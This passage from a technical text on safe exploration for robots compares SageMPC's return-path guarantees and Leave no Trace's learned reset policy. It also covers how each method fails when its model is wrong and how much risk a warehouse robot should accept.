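Here γ_n is the most information that n measurements can provide, β_n sets the width of the confidence intervals, and C depends only on the noise. Unlike earlier bounds for grids, this one doesn't depend on how finely the designers divide the space. If travel within the safe set takes at most T_c, the whole exploration takes at most n*(T + T_c).

They also prove that the robot then misses nothing it could safely have reached with measurements accurate to ε. Suppose it missed a returnable point that could still be safe by a margin of ε. The path to that point must leave the certified region somewhere, and there the lower bound is zero and the upper bound is at least ε. With a gap that large, the robot would have measured there instead of stopping.

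This argument assumes that the robot can go up to the edge of the certified region and come back, as cars, wheeled robots and drones usually can. Prajapat and colleagues give the counterexample of a pendulum that can only turn counter-clockwise, so it can't turn back once it is close enough to detect an obstacle. The guarantee of full exploration doesn't cover such systems, but the safety guarantee does.

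Going back to the safe set after every measurement takes time, so the practical version, SageMPC, plans the next measurement from the robot's current position. Each plan must still end in the safe set. If the robot can't reach anything informative from where it is, it follows its last return path to the safe set and starts again from there.

The researchers tested three versions on a simulated wheeled robot in ten random environments, with four runs in each. In all 40 runs, every version explored the whole safely reachable area without breaking a safety limit. SageMPC finished faster than the version that returned home after each measurement. A version that was also given the maximum rate at which the safety value could change was faster still. In another 40 runs, each version reached the best safe position for a given goal.

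If the runs are independent, forty runs without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 7%. The theorem's guarantee doesn't cover the experiments because they fixed β at 3, which gives intervals of only 1.73 standard deviations each way.

In another demonstration, a simulated car navigated through clutter and around a large obstacle. When its goal was unsafe, it settled on the best position it could safely reach, without exploring the whole area. The longest planning calculation took 259 milliseconds, during which a car at 36 km/h would travel about 2.6 metres.

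The car could stand still anywhere in the certified area, so its planned "return" was to brake to a stop. By itself, this would give closedness without return, because the car doesn't plan a way back to where it started. A separate condition provides the way back by requiring that the places where the car can stop form one connected region and that the car can manoeuvre between neighbouring ones. If a hazard split the region in two, a car that stopped on the far side would have no safe way back.

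A robot with uncertain dynamics needs a method that also learns the dynamics. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) presents one such method, which certifies whole policies.

### A learned reset policy

In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) replace the planned return with a learned one. Their agent needs no model, initial safe set or list of known dangers. It learns one policy for its task and another, the reset policy, for returning to its starting state. Both are neural networks that learn by trial and error.

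The reset policy comes with a function Q_reset(s, a), which estimates how well it could return if the agent took action a in state s. Before each action of the task policy, the agent checks whether

Q_reset(s, a) < Q_min,

where the designers choose the threshold Q_min. If so, it doesn't take the action, and the reset policy takes over. If the reset policy fails to get back in a set number of attempts, a person has to put the robot back, which Eysenbach and colleagues call a hard reset.

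When a successful reset earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, Q_reset estimates the probability of returning under the current reset policy, not the best possible one. An agent whose reset policy is still poor should therefore turn back early, and it can go further as the policy improves.

In the more complex tests, the agent received a reset reward between 0 and 1 at every step, so with a discount factor of 0.99, Q_reset could range from 0 to 100. The usual threshold was 10. If only the starting state earned a reward, an action with a 10% chance of immediate return would score 10, and so would an action that was certain to lead back after 229 steps. A threshold on this scale therefore doesn't guarantee any fixed probability of return.

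The estimates are also unreliable in unfamiliar states, where a network may give almost any value. The agent therefore trains 20 versions of the function and usually stops if any version's estimate falls below the threshold. In a small grid world, this cautious rule kept the agent from exploring when the threshold was high, and the agent did better when it stopped only if all the estimates were too low. In the more complex tests, the choice between the two rules made little difference.

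Eysenbach and colleagues tested the method in simulation. In one task, a robot arm pushed a puck to a target and could knock it out of reach. In another, the "cliff cheetah", a robot learned to run along a 14-metre cliff and could jump off the end.

| Test | What changed | Hard resets |
|---|---|---|
| Grid world | Threshold raised from 0 to 0.4 | 78% fewer |
| Puck | Threshold raised to 80 | 33% fewer |
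| Puck | Learned reset with one attempt, instead of a hard reset after every episode | 64% fewer |
| Puck | Four reset attempts instead of one | A further 2.5 times fewer |
| Cliff cheetah | Learned reset instead of a hard reset after every episode | About 10 times fewer |

With four attempts, the puck task needed about 86% fewer hard resets than standard training, but the reward was up to a quarter lower. On the cliff, the agent with a reset policy also earned a higher final reward, because it spent less time stuck in places it couldn't leave. The grid-world result is a median over ten runs. The others are medians over five runs, excluding any that failed to solve the task, so they may overstate the method's reliability.

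The reset policy can also make a hard task easier to learn. In a peg-insertion test, the robot started with the peg in the hole, and "resetting" meant putting the peg back. At first, the agent moved the peg only a short distance from the hole before resetting. As it got better at inserting the peg, it moved the peg further away, so it practised steadily harder insertions. It solved the task, while an agent that practised only insertion never improved.

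No theorem guarantees that the method is safe. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one and needed a hard reset. If the warehouse robot had to find out by trial whether (H, b) has a return probability of 0.9 or 0.95, it would need roughly 140 attempts, and about 14 of them would end in the stairwell.

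That is acceptable for a puck on a table but not for a robot that one fall would destroy. The method also treats all hard resets as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach. On a real robot, the agent would also have to judge from noisy sensors whether a reset had succeeded.

Brorholt and colleagues' adaptive shields (2026) also stop an agent before a risky action, but they calculate the risk from worst-case transition probabilities, a clearer basis than a network's estimate.

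### When the model is wrong

Suppose the warehouse robot's data never showed the fall after (H, b), so the robot believes that this action always leads to B. The never-expanding and edge-only rules still reject the pair, because B isn't in the safe set. The closedness-only rule and the full check now accept it. So does bounded return, which previously gave the robot no way out of its dock. The only way out it now allows is (H, b), which actually ends in the stairwell one time in ten.

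The edge-only rule can make this mistake too. Suppose an action usually leaves the robot at H but occasionally sends it down the stairwell. If no fall appears in the data, the rule will accept the action. But the error affects only that pair, because each edge-only addition depends on its own support and on Z₀. The full check can use a wrongly certified pair in the return path for other pairs, so one error may add several wrongly certified pairs to the safe set.

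SafeMPC has a similar weakness, because its fallback plan comes from the same model as the plan it replaces. If the model is badly wrong, the system may land outside the predicted ellipsoid. The controller may then find no acceptable new plan, and the rest of the old plan no longer guarantees a return to the safe set. SageMPC relies even more on its model, since it assumes the robot's motion is known exactly. A car that skids on wet leaves could leave its certified path even with a perfect map of the hazards.

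An agent with a learned reset policy makes more mistakes at first than one with a certified return path, but it can learn from them. If it wrongly judges a state to be recoverable, it needs a hard reset, and should then lower its estimate of the chance of recovering from that state and similar ones. An agent with a certified return path should have far fewer accidents, but the first sign of a wrong assumption may be an accident it can't recover from.

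### How much risk to accept

Refusing every risk also has drawbacks. The full check may certify nothing if every action carries some tiny risk, and in the battery example, a strict time limit can rule out a trip that succeeds 4,999 times in 5,000. How much risk is worth taking depends largely on whether the agent can recover from a failure.

Suppose a trip through (H, a) earns 1 and a completed trip through (H, b) earns r. Both take the same time, and each later trip counts for 1% less than the one before. If a fall destroys the robot, (H, b) is better only when r is above about 12. If a person can put the robot back, and this takes as long as five trips, r only has to exceed about 1.7 (ignoring the discount).

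The case against accepting risk is that the agent may not know the probabilities these calculations need. The robot would need about 30,000 trips without an accident to show with 95% confidence that the chance of failure on each trip is below 1 in 10,000. Unless it can practise on a safe analogue, it has to take the risk to measure it. The full check avoids this calculation, but it still depends on the designers' judgement about rare accidents, because they have to supply τ. The calculation above also counts only the robot's losses. If someone may be standing at the bottom of the stairwell, no reward for faster deliveries makes up for the danger to that person.

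Designers can set different standards for getting hurt and getting stuck. They could require closedness at all times, so that the robot never takes an action that might lead to the stairwell, and relax only the return requirement. The robot could then use (H, c) and (H, d) while someone is on duty to fetch it from the yard or the ramp, but it would still not use (H, b) or (F, x).
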